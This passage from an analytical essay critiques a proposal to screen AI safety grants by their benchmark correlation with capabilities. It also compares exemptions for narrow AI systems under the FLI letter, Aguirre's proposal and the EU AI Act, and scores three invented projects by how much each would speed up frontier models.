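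The organisation would fund only projects whose measured ρ is below a published limit, set somewhat lower than ρ_crit. In a stricter version of the model, which accounts for the slow start of early safety research, increasing funding without limit eventually backfires at any ρ above zero. Kapelko therefore considers controlling ρ more important than the size of the fund.

### Is a correlation a leak?

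The rule assumes that a correlation across models gives the share of a grant that ends up advancing capability. Ren and colleagues' correlation describes how existing models rank on a benchmark, and they did not measure that share. A grant pays for new work, such as a training method, and the effect of that work on capability depends on what the researchers do and publish.

The share of variance that two rankings have in common is the square of their correlation, not the correlation itself, so it is 4% at ρ = 0.2 and 64% at ρ = 0.8. If leakage equaled that share, the project with ρ = 0.2 would leak a fifth as much as Kapelko assumes. But there is no good reason to think that leakage equals either the correlation or its square.

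Negative correlations cause another problem. WMDP's test of biological weapons knowledge has a correlation of −87.5% among chat models. Under the formula, $1 million spent on such a project would buy 1.875 times as much safety as $1 million spent on a project with zero correlation, and would also slow AI progress. Kapelko avoids this by restricting ρ to values between 0 and 1. But if negative values are rounded up to zero, removing weapons knowledge gets the same perfect score as a benchmark that scores models at random.

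The measurements are also too uncertain for a strict cut-off. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.55. The correlation between one R-Judge score and MMLU, for instance, fell from 0.85 to 0.16 as Wang and colleagues added models. An unchanged project built around that score would have gone from clearly failing a limit of 0.4 to clearly passing it.

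κ can't come from where Kapelko suggests. The proposal is to take it from the average capability spillover per dollar of interpretability research in the 2024 benchmark study. But Ren and colleagues didn't estimate spillovers per dollar, and they left out research on transparency, which includes interpretability.

Kapelko acknowledges that some useful research will always have a ρ above zero and that there is no accepted way to tell whether an interpretability project favours safety, but replies that funders today don't measure ρ at all, so at worst the new fund would repeat their choices. This argument ignores the effect of the deals that pay for the fund. In Kapelko's model, cooperation between companies brings deployment forward, and most of those deals don't happen today. If the fund spends the fees no better than existing funders do, the world gets more alignment research but also a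 faster race, and could end up worse off.

Kapelko's proposal also creates a conflict of interest. Participants would vote on how to spend the money or delegate their votes to experts. The participants include the AI companies, which would benefit if estimates understated how much a project advances capabilities. Publishing the estimates would help, but outsiders would still need the data to check them.

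A funder could keep the idea of a limit but replace ρ with a test of a fixed model's general capability before and after the funded method is applied. That would at least measure the method's own effect. It still wouldn't measure what other developers do with a published idea, and it wouldn't produce a percentage that fits into Kapelko's equations.

### Exemptions for narrow systems

Proposals to limit frontier AI need a simpler test because a regulator can't study every project in detail. They usually set a boundary and leave everything outside it unrestricted.

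*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in 2023, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It said that this did not mean a pause in AI development in general. The letter didn't define how to measure power, but a protein model can do things that GPT-4 can't, so "more powerful" has to mean more powerful overall.

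Anthony Aguirre, who helped found that institute, proposes a more detailed test in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He is mainly worried about systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and would be much more permissive toward systems that lack at least one of these. AlphaFold is extremely good at one task but has neither generality nor autonomy, so it would be permitted. A coding agent is harder to classify because, although its job may be narrow, it usually runs on a general model and works for hours by itself.

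The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models without banning them. It defines them as models that show significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations face extra duties because the law presumes that they pose systemic risks. A general-purpose model that a hospital uses for a beneficial purpose still counts as general-purpose under this definition, which seems right because the same model can do other work.

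Compute is easier to check than generality, but it is a poor substitute for it. AlphaFold 2 took fewer than 10²² operations to train, so any of these thresholds would exempt it. But a threshold of 10²⁶ would also exempt some frontier models, since Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, puts most of the company's 2026 Claude models below it.

Narrow systems can also be dangerous in their own field. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because the concern there was biological weapons and not general capability.

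### Scoring three invented projects

Suppose a funder is considering three projects. One team wants to train a model from scratch to predict how well enzymes work. Another wants to use reinforcement learning to train an open general model to repair software, rewarding it when the repaired program passes its tests. The third, a safety team, wants to train a general model to find mistakes in other models' work and to publish the method.

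The funder estimates how many hours sooner each project would bring more capable frontier models (all numbers here are invented). It adds the direct effect of the project's methods, data and model parameters to the indirect effect of the money, staff and publicity it attracts. It then multiplies the total by the share of that total that would not have happened anyway.

| Project | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Share that is additional | Score |
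|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein model | 0 hours | 2 hours | 50% | 1 hour |
| Code-repair agent | 20 hours | 10 hours | 10% | 3 hours |
| Critique model | 12 hours | 2 hours | 50% | 7 hours |

The funder assigns the protein model no direct effect because it shares no parameters with general models and its design is unlikely to help them. It assigns the code-repair agent the largest effect because training on programming tends to improve related skills, and the agent is the easiest of the three to sell. But many companies already train such agents, so the funder assumes that 90% of the effect would happen anyway. The critique model has a smaller total effect, although a larger share of it would not happen otherwise.

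This ranks the safety project last, but only because of a guess about how much of the code-repair project's effect is additional. If the code-repair team has found a training trick that others would miss for a while, that share might be 40%, which would raise the project's score to 12 hours, the worst of the three. Someone who knows the field well could defend either figure. The scores also leave out benefits, and the critique model might reduce risk by enough to justify 7 hours or even 70.

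The other proposals would rank the projects differently. On the X-Risk Sheet, the code-repair agent would probably get all four ticks and the critique model two or three. The protein model might get none, unless someone counts predicting enzymes as "general prediction". A rule exempting narrow systems would clearly cover the protein model, but it would be hard to apply to the code-repair agent, which has a narrow purpose but is built on a general model.

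The result of Kapelko's rule would depend on which benchmark the funder picks. Most chat models would predict enzymes little better than chance, so their ranking would be mostly noise and ρ would be close to zero. The protein model would then get a good mark for a reason unrelated to leakage. The critique model's ρ could be high or low depending on what the score rewards. If critique models behaved like the models tested on R-Judge, a score that rewards catching mistakes would correlate with general knowledge, while one that rewards leaving correct work alone would barely do so.

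An applicant who knows this can choose the measure with the lower correlation. A team could also game the scores by checking for side effects only on old benchmarks such as COPA, where GPT-4o already scored 100%, so no improvement can show up. Or it could move its faster training code into a separate project with another funder. The funder can prevent some of this by choosing the tests itself, keeping them secret until the end, and asking about the team's related work.

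Paying in stages would reduce some of the uncertainty at the start. After a small pilot, the funder could compare the critique model with the general model it came from on unrelated tasks. If the critique model were much better at mathematics and programming, the funder would need to raise its estimate of the direct effect, and could ask the team to share the method only with people working on oversight. The funder couldn't learn from a pilot when another laboratory would have found the same method, or what a company will build with it.

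Such a score can miss a lot, as RLHF shows. An X-Risk Sheet filled in honestly for RLHF in 2017 would have had a tick under "general goals", but a funder could not have used it to predict how popular ChatGPT would become.
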